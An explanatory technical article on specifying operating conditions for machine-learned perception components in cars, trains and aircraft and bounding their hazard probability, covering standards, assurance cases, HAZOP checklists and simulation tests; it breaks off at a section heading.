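# Specifying operational design conditions for perception components and bounding the hazard probability under them

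## Perception errors, operating conditions and hazards

A perception component turns sensor data from an automated car, train or aircraft into a description of the surroundings, such as "car ahead, 30 m". The data may be camera images, radar returns or LiDAR point clouds (distances measured with laser pulses). Usually, a tracker then uses the description to follow each object over time, and a planner uses it to choose speed and path. Developers usually build perception components with machine learning, and all of these components make errors, at a rate that depends on light, weather, distance and scene. Before putting one into service, engineers therefore have to state the conditions in which it is reliable enough and show how rarely its errors will endanger the vehicle under those conditions.

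### A stopped car, in clear light and in rain

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a car driving at 40 km/h through a small city towards another car that has stopped in its lane. The moving car uses a LiDAR detector that runs ten times a second. Each sensor reading and the resulting output make up a frame. A frame contains a false negative if the stopped car is missing from the output. It contains a false positive if the output shows a car where the road is empty. Both are misperceptions, which are outputs that differ from the true state of the scene. Reporting a real car at the wrong distance is also a misperception.

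Even in clear summer daylight, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of the frames from uncrowded scenes, or about once every two seconds at ten frames a second. Most of these misses are harmless. The tracker keeps a car in its record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so isolated misses do not affect braking.

By the figures of Salay and colleagues, a car braking comfortably at 2.0 m/s² starts to slow about 35 m from the obstacle and would stop 4 m short of it. The worst point for it to stop braking is 19.65 m from the obstacle, when it has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates as hard as it can (3.0 m/s²) for five frames, or half a second, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.3 m left. An emergency stop from that speed takes 15.6 m, so the car hits the obstacle. It takes nine misses to lose the track and five more without braking to cause this collision, so the minimum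 is 14. Fourteen or more misses do not always cause it, though. Two separate runs of nine are harmless because the tracker recovers in between.

That count applies only to one car, one tracker and one speed limit, and no general rule gives the number of misses a vehicle can tolerate. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway simulations in which losing the lead vehicle from perception for more than 0.4 s was enough to delay emergency braking, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 s late on average.

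Rain makes misses more frequent, but how they are grouped matters at least as much. Salay and colleagues point out that errors caused by precipitation disturbing the sensor can be treated as independent from frame to frame, whereas a car whose surface reflects the laser poorly will be missed in frame after frame. At a 5% miss rate, fourteen misses during one approach are very unlikely if they are independent, but not if they share a cause. A wet road also lengthens the stopping distance, so fewer misses are enough to prevent the vehicle from stopping in time, just when the detector produces more of them.

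### Error, hazard, accident, risk

A component error is a fault in a component's output, such as a stopped car missing from one frame. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle closing on the stopped car without braking. The accident is the resulting collision. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a bump at walking pace and a crash at 40 km/h carry different risks even if they are equally probable.

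Most perception errors never become hazards. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how much braking or steering each error would demand of the vehicle. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds. Ordinary detection scores don't show this, because a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane counts as much as a missed car 10 m ahead on a collision course. False positives can also lead to unnecessary braking. In one recording, a phantom car stayed in front of the vehicle for 19 s, and braking for it would have slowed the vehicle by about 26 km/h. The percentages depend on the thresholds and come from recordings in which no planner acted on the detector's output. Kaul and colleagues therefore offer their measures for sorting errors, not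 as a replacement for tests of the whole driving system.

Hazards can arise without any perception error (slippery road, failed brakes), and many pass without an accident. In the stop-and-go runs of the LiDAR simulation, collisions were less common than on the highway, but the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank below one metre in 34.6% of runs, against 2.3% with normal perception. The accident model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes a class of accidents that occur only if perception and driving policy both fail in the same dangerous situation. Driving policy failures dominated the results, largely because the model's input probability for perception failures was small.

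A crash rate therefore cannot be inferred from a detection score. Salay and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier safety-case template. Its sample claims were that the vehicle would have at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector would recognise 87% of traffic-light images, but the template did not connect them.

### Why reliability needs stated conditions

Engineers can specify what each part of a conventional program must do and check it against that specification, but no one can write down which patterns of pixels or laser points make up a car. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component, which "will always be incomplete" because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, designers have to assume that similar inputs produce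 similar outputs. Sometimes the component has learned an irrelevant feature, as with a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Training also tends to raise accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones.

A single error rate is an average over the mix of conditions in the test data. Suppose a detector misses 5% of cars in dry weather and 20% in rain. The same detector has an overall miss rate of 6.5% where it rains 10% of the time and 9.5% where it rains 30% of the time. Reporting a separate rate for each condition avoids this dependence on the mix.

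Each rate also needs a margin for the limited size of the test. This is usually provided by an upper confidence bound, a value computed from test data that lies above the true error probability in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 99%. Salay and colleagues measured a miss rate of 5.2% on 1,479 frames of uncrowded scenes and 4.5% on 67 frames of crowded ones. The upper bounds were 6.7% and 11.0% respectively, with a wider margin for crowded scenes because the sample was so small.

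Choosing the conditions is hard because, as Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, descriptions of an operating domain rest on human understanding of what varies, and a learned component may be sensitive to something else. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) studied a camera detector in the stopped-car scene and grouped street images by weather, place, time of day and image quality. Their method marked a group of snowy daytime images as reliable and a group of overcast daytime images as unreliable, which few people would have predicted.

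### Operational design domain and operational design conditions

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road automation. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (Cho, 2020) recounts that the engineering society SAE proposed it in response to the technical limits of driving systems. SAE's standard J3016 (SAE International, 2021) defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and required features of road or traffic. One of its examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The wording is open to dispute, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous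 terms in earlier definitions.

Some limits on operating conditions come from perception and others from driving. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the examples of low, bright sun impairing a camera for perception and water or ice on the road for driving. Once developers have written down the limits, they have to show that the vehicle is safe within them, detects when conditions exceed them, and then reaches a safe state.

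Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, argue that specifying a train's surroundings is not enough to ensure safety. Following a 2020 proposal by Khastgir, they note that a train can be inside its ODD and still be dangerous because its sensors fail to perceive what is there or because a person misunderstands the system. To address this, they use the operational design condition (ODC), which adds the capabilities of the system and of the human to the ODD. They group both kinds of capability into recognition, judgement and action.

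Fog thick enough to blind the sensors can reasonably be excluded from the ODD, since an ODD describes the conditions for which that particular system was designed. But a description of the surroundings cannot exclude every condition in which the vehicle should not drive itself. On a clear, dry city street, mud on the LiDAR window or a sleeping safety driver does not change the weather, the road or the traffic, yet the vehicle should not be driving itself. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for road vehicles in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* by considering the vehicle's internal status.

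Status is more practical than capability because a monitor can check whether a sensor window is clean, while whether the detector is currently "capable" is close to what the whole analysis is meant to determine. From here on, ODC means the ODD together with the required state of the system and of any human operator.

ISO (2023) covers operational design conditions (ODC) only in an informative annex to ISO 34503, its standard on writing an ODD, while China has a national standard devoted to them. Under that standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), developers mark each element of the ODC as allowed or not allowed and may include only elements that the driving system can identify continuously. A more general Chinese standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), also requires the system to check continuously whether its ODC are met. A mandatory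 successor will replace it on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

### The assurance case and its diagram

An assurance case, or safety case where safety is the only concern, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top box holds the main claim, and each level below breaks a claim into smaller ones until test results or analyses can support them directly. The stopped-car case of Salay and colleagues uses these elements:

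| Element | What it holds | In the stopped-car case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | Misperceptions lead to a crash with no more than a stated probability |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Treat crowded and uncrowded scenes separately, then add their contributions |
| Solution | Evidence for a lowest-level goal | The miss rate on 1,479 test frames, with its bound |
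| Context | The setting in which the claim applies | Clear summer daylight in a small city |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as given | All other parts of the vehicle work as designed |

Salay and colleagues assign a number to each claim in a safety case and a formula to each strategy, so that the limit at the top can be calculated from the limits at the bottom. Many safety cases connect their levels with informal reasoning instead. In the calculated version, generalising from samples happens only at the lowest level, where the evidence is. This makes the argument easy to check and update, since retraining a detector changes a few numbers at the bottom but not the structure. The calculation cannot reveal a dangerous situation that nobody thought to include, so the argument also depends on a separate hazard analysis.

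### The main standards

Several standards and guidance documents divide this work among them:

- SAE J3016 classifies driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and contains the usual definition of the ODD.
- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse.
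- ISO/PAS 8800 extends road-vehicle safety engineering to components built with artificial intelligence, including their data.
- UL 4600 sets out what the safety case of an autonomous product should address.
- EN 50126 lays down the safety life cycle of a railway system, including the setting of tolerable hazard rates, and EN 50129 the safety case for electronic signalling systems.
- The guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives for machine learning in aviation, among them a description of the operating domain.

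The stopped car that an intact LiDAR misses in the rain falls under ISO 21448. If the LiDAR had broken, ISO 26262 would apply.

Engineers follow roughly the same steps in every industry. They first state the conditions, say a city street in dry daylight with clean sensors. A risk analysis then sets the tolerable hazard rate, which here is the highest acceptable rate at which the vehicle closes on a stopped car without braking. From that rate and the number of stopped cars the vehicle meets, designers derive limits on perception errors, such as how often the detector may miss a car 14 or more times in one approach. Tests give an upper confidence bound on that frequency for each condition, and the assurance case combines the results of all these steps into an argument. If the bound exceeds the limit, the engineers improve the detector, add a second sensor, or take rain out of the conditions,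 and then calculate again.

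## Writing down the conditions for the vehicle and for the component

Experts can write down the operating conditions by choosing attributes from a standard list, setting a permitted range for each, naming exclusions and stating how the attributes depend on one another. These conditions describe the vehicle's surroundings, but a camera detector receives only pixels, so the experts then have to restate the conditions as properties of its data.

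### Attributes, ranges, exclusions and dependences

The British standards body, BSI, published a widely used list of attributes as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It sorts them into scenery (roads, junctions, tunnels), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO drew on the list for ISO 34503, and BSI withdrew the original in March 2025. BSI reused the number for *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

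PAS 1883 suggests bands for many attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h, heavy up to 50 mm/h and violent up to 100 mm/h, with cloudbursts above that. Day means more than 2,000 lx of ambient light, and night less than 1 lx. Snowfall is hard to measure directly, so its bands are based on visibility, which is more than 1 km in light snow and less than 0.5 km in heavy snow.

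Exclusions need to be written down because any condition not explicitly excluded is usually treated as permitted. Under PAS 1883, if a developer permits roundabouts without further detail, the vehicle has to handle all of them, from mini-roundabouts to large ones with traffic lights.

Dependences between conditions are harder to write down. PAS 1883 gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. It also presents one sample ODD as both a checklist and text. The checklist permits motorways but has no place for the condition, added in the text, that rain rules them out. The format rules in ISO's *Road Vehicles*, the full text of ISO 34503, therefore cover conditional statements as well as inclusions and exclusions, and call for objective boundaries.

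Trains need a different list. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) keeps the ISO bands for rain, snow and light but replaces much of the scenery. It adds track gauge, the clearance a train needs on either side, the train control system, and a fourth top-level category for tasks such as letting passengers on and off. It includes some attributes only because they affect perception. For example, rails are normally the colour of steel or rust, but some railways paint them white to keep them cooler, which could confuse a system that finds the track by camera.

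### A short specification for a forward camera

For the car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, a specification might look like this. The values are illustrative.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | City streets | Tunnels | None |
| Light | 2,000 lx or more | Sun ahead and less than 15° above the horizon | None |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Snow and hail | Above 2.5 mm/h, lower limits on speed and distance |
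| Visibility | 500 m or more | Fog below that limit | None |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h | Anything faster | 30 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm/h |
| Distance to a stopped car | 5 to 50 m | Anything outside that range | 5 to 35 m in rain above 2.5 mm/h |
| Camera | Clean window, working wiper | Any known fault | None |

The last row concerns the state of the system, which makes this an ODC and not just an ODD. The distance row differs from the others because a car can stay off the road in heavy rain, but it can't avoid being 80 m from a stopped car at some point. The row means that the safety argument does not rely on any detection beyond 50 m.

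The speed and distance limits have to be set together. At 40 km/h, the vehicle has to start braking about 35 m from a stopped car to brake comfortably. A detection range of 50 m leaves 15 m, or 1.35 s, to detect the car before then. In rain, the range drops to 35 m, which would leave no time at 40 km/h. At 30 km/h, braking at the same rate begins about 21 m away, so the 35 m range leaves about 1.6 s.

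### From moderate rain to image properties

Some of these limits convert easily. A camera with focal length *f*, measured in pixels, shows an object of width *W* at distance *Z* as *fW/Z* pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide covers 36 pixels at 50 m and 51 pixels at 35 m, so "up to 50 m" becomes "at least 36 pixels wide". With a lens of twice the focal length, the same car covers 72 pixels at 50 m, so changing the camera changes the component's specification but not the vehicle's.

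A visibility condition for the vehicle can be converted into a contrast limit for a camera. PAS 1883 recommends specifying visibility by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Over a distance *d*, the fraction of light that remains is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/range. Over 50 m, 74% remains when the range is 500 m, and 22% remains in fog with a range of 100 m. The contrast of a dark car against a bright horizon falls to about the same fraction. This conversion suits a camera but not a LiDAR or radar, because the range is defined for visible light.

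Rain is harder to convert into a condition for the camera. The number of drops on the camera window depends on drop size, wind, the speed of the car and the wiper. Most of these can differ between two showers of 5 mm/h, so "moderate rain" covers a range of images, some nearly clear and some with a drop hiding the stopped car. Engineers have to measure that range with the camera mounted as it will be in service. They can then state, for example, the largest share of the window that drops may cover.

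### A separate domain for the learned part

Aviation engineers explicitly separate the conditions for the vehicle from those for the component. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, lays groundwork for a process standard on AI in aviation. It starts from the operating domain of the whole aircraft and allocates parts of it to lower levels, as engineers do with requirements. The two lowest levels, each with its own domain, are the "ML constituent", which includes the software that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs, and the learned model inside it.

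One example is a function used during take-off. The constituent that contains the model has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at sea level. The constituent will still receive inputs from lower airfields, and it has to send them to another function instead of the model.

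Developers of road vehicles face the same problem under ISO/PAS 8800 when a component meets its requirements in only part of its input space. If a camera detector is reliable by day but not at dusk, restricting only the detector's specification would leave the vehicle driving at dusk without a reliable detector. The developers have to retrain the detector, add a sensor for dusk, or exclude dusk from the vehicle's ODD.

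Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data that can arrive in operation into ordinary data, edge cases with one parameter at its limit, and corner cases with several at their limits. Some corner cases never occur. For example, no aircraft stands still at 15,000 ft, because no runway is that high. Other data only appear to belong to the domain. A scaling error can turn an altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, which looks valid, although comparing it with an independent sensor may expose the error.

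An incomplete list of parameters causes a more serious problem, which Kaakai and colleagues call "novelty" data. Suppose the specification lists only altitude and Mach number, and the aircraft flies in warmer air than in the training data. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft, the model may produce an output that suits Mach 0.225. Both points lie inside the written domain, so a monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number will not detect the error. A camera specification that limits rainfall but not drops on the window has the same weakness.

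### What the method produced for collision avoidance

EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires operating conditions to be described for both the whole system and its learned part, but does not prescribe how. It calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for those of the learned part. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) presents a process for writing both, using a table format based on ISO 34503. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) develops this process further.

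Developers first describe how people will use the system, then define its operational domain and identify which functions are learned. They ask whether each system attribute matters to the learned component, either as a physical range or because it affects how the data are distributed. They convert the attributes into quantities the component receives, add sensor characteristics, and search standards and existing datasets for other influences. Experts then review the result. Unlike the system's table, the component's table has a column for each attribute's statistical distribution and another for the sensor that supplies it.

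Werner and colleagues applied this to PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Its neural networks compress large tables of precalculated advice, with a vertical network for climbing and descending and another network for turning. The system's domain has 37 entries, and the vertical network's has 16. The vertical network's domain omits absolute altitude because only the difference in height between the two aircraft is relevant. The limit on that difference follows from other entries. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 ft/min while the other descends at the same rate, they move 10,000 ft apart in the 60 s the network must cover.

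They judge that the process fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. They count 16 attributes for the horizontal network, compared with 6 in an earlier specification by the research consortium MLEAP. The MLEAP specification does not mention aircraft type, so helicopters could end up in the training data. It also leaves out how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice.

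A longer list does not by itself show that a system is safer, and Werner and colleagues did not test whether a network built to their list performs better. Some entries are also unrealistic, such as a pilot reaction time of 0 s, which follows earlier research, and a GPS error of zero. Most of the distributions are still blank because they depend on data not yet collected. PYCASX receives positions and speeds from GPS and radio broadcasts, so the application never had to turn weather into image properties. Werner and colleagues recommend trying the process on a more data-driven case.

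### Checking every component of a train

In Louhichi and Sassi's railway method, engineers revise the conditions as they analyse the risk. They begin with a broad ODD from a taxonomy and identify the hazards within it. If the risk from a hazard is acceptable, the associated conditions stay in the ODD. If not, the engineers look for measures such as external barriers and assess the risk again. If the risk is still too high, they collect the conditions that lead to it in a "sub-ODD" and work on the hazard at the level of subsystems and components, where they also divide up the tolerable hazard rate. The sub-ODDs for a hazard are then combined to restrict the original ODD.

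Engineers have to check that each component works in every condition that the train's ODD permits. Suppose the ODD permits rain up to 25 mm/h, the brakes meet their requirements up to 50 mm/h, and the camera detector meets its requirements up to 7.6 mm/h. If the train needs both components, it may run only in rain up to 7.6 mm/h.

Louhichi and Sassi also use the "restricted ODD", an idea from a 2018 thesis by Colwell. The ODD stays fixed during operation, whereas the restricted ODD covers only the conditions the system can handle at a given moment, for instance after losing a sensor. Their version for the ODC also accounts for what the human operator can currently do. They propose the method for a light rural train called Draisy and leave its application to a real railway for later work.

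### Missing attributes, combinations and vague words

Experts cannot tell from a finished list what is missing from it. In the format of Werner and colleagues, any attribute not on the list counts as having no effect until someone checks that assumption. In the railway taxonomy, permitting a zone also permits everything in it that the ODD does not exclude. An oversight therefore makes the domain larger. The take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues includes such a case, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off and the real domain may therefore extend to Mach 0.5. As a partial remedy, Werner and colleagues recommend tracing the signal from the object to the sensor and listing everything that acts on it. For a camera, that means the paint of the car ahead, the rain in between, the windscreen and the lens.

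Even a complete list of conditions has more combinations than any expert will consider. Counting dry weather and no snow as bands, PAS 1883 has 6 bands for rain, 4 for snow, 3 for light, 3 for cloud and 13 for wind, which gives 2,808 combinations before counting roads and traffic. A table of separate ranges permits every combination of its entries, including the heaviest rain, dimmest light and greatest distance all at once. A detector can pass at each of these limits separately and fail when they occur together. PAS 1883 calls for developers to consider combined weather effects, while Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon list no combinations and leave them to development and testing.

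Vague words are easier to fix, but replacing them with numbers is not enough. "Heavy rain" in PAS 1883 still covers a wide range, from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, and the band between day and night runs from 1 to 2,000 lx. The classification also depends on the averaging time, so one minute of rain at 60 mm/h in an otherwise dry hour counts as violent rain over that minute but light rain over the hour. PAS 1883 therefore requires rain limits to be given with a time interval and area, and BSI included detailed examples for rain and wind in the scope of the newer guide.

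Its own samples show how easy it is to be imprecise. The checklist for a trial in a London park permits snow and standing water in "small depths only" without giving a figure, and the text version omits even that restriction. Another sample permits bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius under 2 mm. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, which would allow bends with a radius of more than 500 m.

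### Subdivision, machine-readable formats and iteration

One way to handle the problem of combinations is to divide the domain more finely. Kaakai and colleagues describe the "micro-ODD", proposed by Koopman, Osyk and Weast in 2019, as a part of an ODD with its own bounds on safety-relevant parameters and its own validation tests. The camera specification could have one micro-ODD for rain up to 2.5 mm/h and another for rain above that, each with its own speed limit. Such a division captures dependences that a single table cannot, but each part needs test data. If 100,000 images were spread evenly over the 2,808 weather combinations, each combination would have about 36. Subdivision is therefore useful only where the detector's behaviour or the permitted driving differs.

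Machine-readable formats allow a specification to be checked automatically. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, mentions ASAM OpenODD as such a format, then in development. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* describes it as an XML-based language that can express road geometry and the number and speed of vehicles, and can help measure how much of an ODD the tests cover. OpenODD does not deal with training datasets, so Rabe proposes writing the ODD as a set of scenarios, removing implausible ones such as a car crossing a motorway, and linking each remaining scenario to the recorded data that show it. These links would show which scenarios have too little data. Rabe has yet to evaluate the method on public driving datasets.

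Software of this kind can find contradictions and empty cells, but only among the attributes someone has entered. It would not flag a specification that omits air temperature.

Developers find missing attributes mostly through iteration. Under PAS 1883, they build up an ODD step by step, adding attributes and widening ranges. Kaakai and colleagues feed unexpected data from tests and service back into the specification, and Louhichi and Sassi return to the risk analysis when a new hazard appears. Iteration works well for conditions that are common and do little harm at first. Service experience comes too late for a rare condition that can cause a collision, so before the vehicle goes into service, developers have to search for the conditions in which the detector fails.

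## Finding the conditions in which perception fails

To find the conditions in which perception fails, engineers trace the path from the light source to the component's output, list whatever could disturb it, and then test the component in those conditions. According to the summary of ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers begin this search after they have identified the hazards and decided how much risk may remain. They look for weaknesses in the specification and the implementation, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scene, such as rain or low sun, that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

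### Guide words along the sensing chain

The usual method of analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. Engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and combine each property of the flow, such as pressure, with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they imagine a deviation and work out its causes and consequences.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied the method to computer vision by treating information as the flow. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, whose electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations: light sources, medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Whatever causes a loss of information is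 a "visual hazard" and belongs to the location where the loss first occurs. (Most visual hazards are only possible causes of a hazard in the sense of the safety standards.)

Each location has its own parameters. The medium's parameters include its transparency and the particles in it, such as raindrops. Zendel and colleagues used the seven standard guide words and added ten for space and time, such as "in front of/behind" and "faster/slower". Pairing the 17 guide words with 52 parameters gave 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location and compared their results. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later dissertation, reports over 1,000 entries.

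### One row for low sun

In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, low sun falls under the location "light sources", the parameter "position" and the guide word "in front of". The light source is part of the scene and shines directly into the camera. The checklist lists the effects as overexposure of part of the image, reflections from the optics, false rays, and blooming, in which a bright spot spills over into neighbouring pixels. Under the parameter "intensity", it adds that strong sources outshine weak ones. When a car approaches a stopped car, the weak sources would be the stopped car's brake lights.

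These entries cover only what happens up to the image. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) instead applies the guide words to errors in the output that the planner receives. "No" means a missed object, "as well as" means an object that is not there, and "other than" means a wrong classification. The paper also adds "intermittent", for an object that appears, disappears and reappears.

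Many of the examples are real. A system for guiding aircraft on taxiways detected joints in the concrete as painted lines ("more"), and a Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"). In the fatal Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's software identified the pedestrian as such only 1.2 s before impact ("late"). Before that, it had repeatedly changed her classification ("intermittent"), each time discarding the record of her movement.

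Their tables have nine columns. The row below fills them in for low sun and the stopped car, with causes from the checklist. The entries are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic emergency braking |
| Parameter | Presence of a vehicle ahead |
| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | The stopped car is missing from the output |
| Hazard | The vehicle closes on the stopped car without braking |
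| Situation | City street, 40 km/h, low sun ahead |
| Consequences | Collision at up to 40 km/h |
| Causes | Overexposure around the car, reflections in the lens, blooming, outshone brake lights |
| Derived safety requirement | Add a radar, or do not drive automatically towards a low sun |

The guide word "as well as" gives a row in which the component reports a reflection in the lens as an object and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. "Intermittent" gives a row in which the sun flashes between buildings and the stopped car disappears from the output for several frames at a time.

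The row gives engineers a candidate triggering condition, "sun ahead and low", but no number for "low". The camera specification's limit of 15° above the horizon has to come from tests.

### From a checklist to candidate conditions

Many entries in a generic checklist do not matter for a given task. Zendel and colleagues tried out their checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distances from the images of two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to verify from the available images. They considered the remaining 289 relevant and reworded about a fifth of them to suit the task.

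They then searched three public test datasets for these 289 entries. KITTI, a collection of street recordings, contained 76 of them, and two sets of indoor images contained 34 and 57. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together were missing from all three. Developers who test only on data like these have no results for most of their candidate conditions.

The experts judged fairly well which image regions would be difficult. On each dataset, all six stereo algorithms had a higher error rate in the regions the experts had marked than in the whole images, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the regions did not explain the difference. The KITTI factors are less reliable, because the laser measurements used as reference covered only about 37% of the pixels in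 the marked regions. Reflections and very dark materials disturb the laser too. The experiment supports the checklist as a guide to difficult images, but it does not give an error rate for any car detector, because the algorithms tested were not learned detectors.

Other researchers have extended the analysis to more sensors. According to *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), a HAZOP for LiDAR found conditions that affect both camera and LiDAR, such as reflective and transparent surfaces. Another group drew cause-and-effect trees for camera, radar and LiDAR that run from signal emission to object identification.

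### What the lists can miss

Combinations are as hard to cover here as in a written ODD, because analysts consider one parameter and one guide word at a time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has a separate category for faults that act together. In its example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which then condenses. The crack falls under ISO 26262 and the condensation under ISO 21448, so two teams working from separate lists could both overlook the combination. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately and leave common-cause failures to later work.

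People also fill in the tables from what they know about light and lenses, which would be unlikely to lead anyone to the overcast daytime images that Salvi, Trapp and Weiss found unreliable. A few cells in the checklist also contain only the word "MISSING", including the one for light sources in regularly spaced positions.

Some methods search for conditions that are not yet on the list. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer used a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, to link known triggering conditions to the performance limits of a LiDAR system (*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, 2023). They and two colleagues then proposed new conditions and used real LiDAR data to accept or reject them (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2023).

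Engineers can also search for these conditions in simulation. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents generate scene layouts, and a simulator runs the navigation software in each one. When the software violates its safety limits, the framework records the layout as a previously unknown unsafe scenario that engineers can reproduce. Because the scenarios vary the arrangement of objects, this approach is better suited to finding failures caused by occlusion and narrow passages than those caused by glare.

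### Extracting a domain from a required performance

Testing should lead to a decision about each candidate condition. Engineers can admit the condition if the component meets its requirement there, restrict it if the component does so only with a further limit, such as a shorter distance, or exclude it otherwise.

*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives a procedure for finding the conditions in which a system fails. Engineers write the requirement as a formula that software can check during every run, such as "the distance from the lane centre is always less than half the lane width". They then run the system through a grid of conditions without examining its internals. The conditions in which it meets the requirement form its operational design domain, and it needs more training in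 the rest.

Sun tried this on two driving agents in the simulator CARLA. One agent converts each camera image directly into driving commands. The other first estimates quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and passes them to a conventional controller. The grid combined noon, sunset or night with cloud, rain or fog at one of three strengths, for 27 conditions. In each condition, each agent drove 100 runs on a straight road and another 100 through a junction, with a random number of other cars and pedestrians.

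The violation rate had to be below 5%. Leaving the lane counted as a violation for both agents. For the agent with distance estimates, a total distance error of 3 m or more over five frames also counted as a violation, and its average error had to stay below 0.2 m.

The direct agent did not meet the requirement in any condition. Its lowest violation rate was 6%, on the straight road in light rain at noon. The agent with distance estimates met the requirement on the straight road in 12 of the 27 conditions: any level of cloud, light or medium rain, and light fog, each at noon and at sunset. At the junction, it met the requirement in only nine conditions, none of them with fog. It did not meet the requirement at night on either task. Even under light cloud, where it violated its limits in only 1% of cases, its average distance error on the straight road was 0.24 m.

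The two parts of the requirement sometimes gave different results. On the straight road at noon, the violation rate was 9% in both medium and heavy fog, but the average distance error was 0.19 m in medium fog and 0.80 m in heavy fog. Medium fog would have passed on average error alone. Sun concludes that such averages predict driving performance poorly.

Some of the decisions are less certain than they appear in the list. The agent's violation rate in medium rain at sunset was 3%, but if that means three runs out of 100, the true rate could be above 5%. The published domain for the junction also leaves out light fog at sunset, although the values measured in those conditions (1% and 0.17 m) meet both limits.

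"Medium rain" here means a setting between 30 and 70 on the simulator's scale, which has no fixed relation to millimetres per hour. Sun acknowledges that simulation tests alone cannot cover real driving. The tests also covered complete driving agents, so a violation may come from the controller rather than perception.

### Carrying a threshold into another condition

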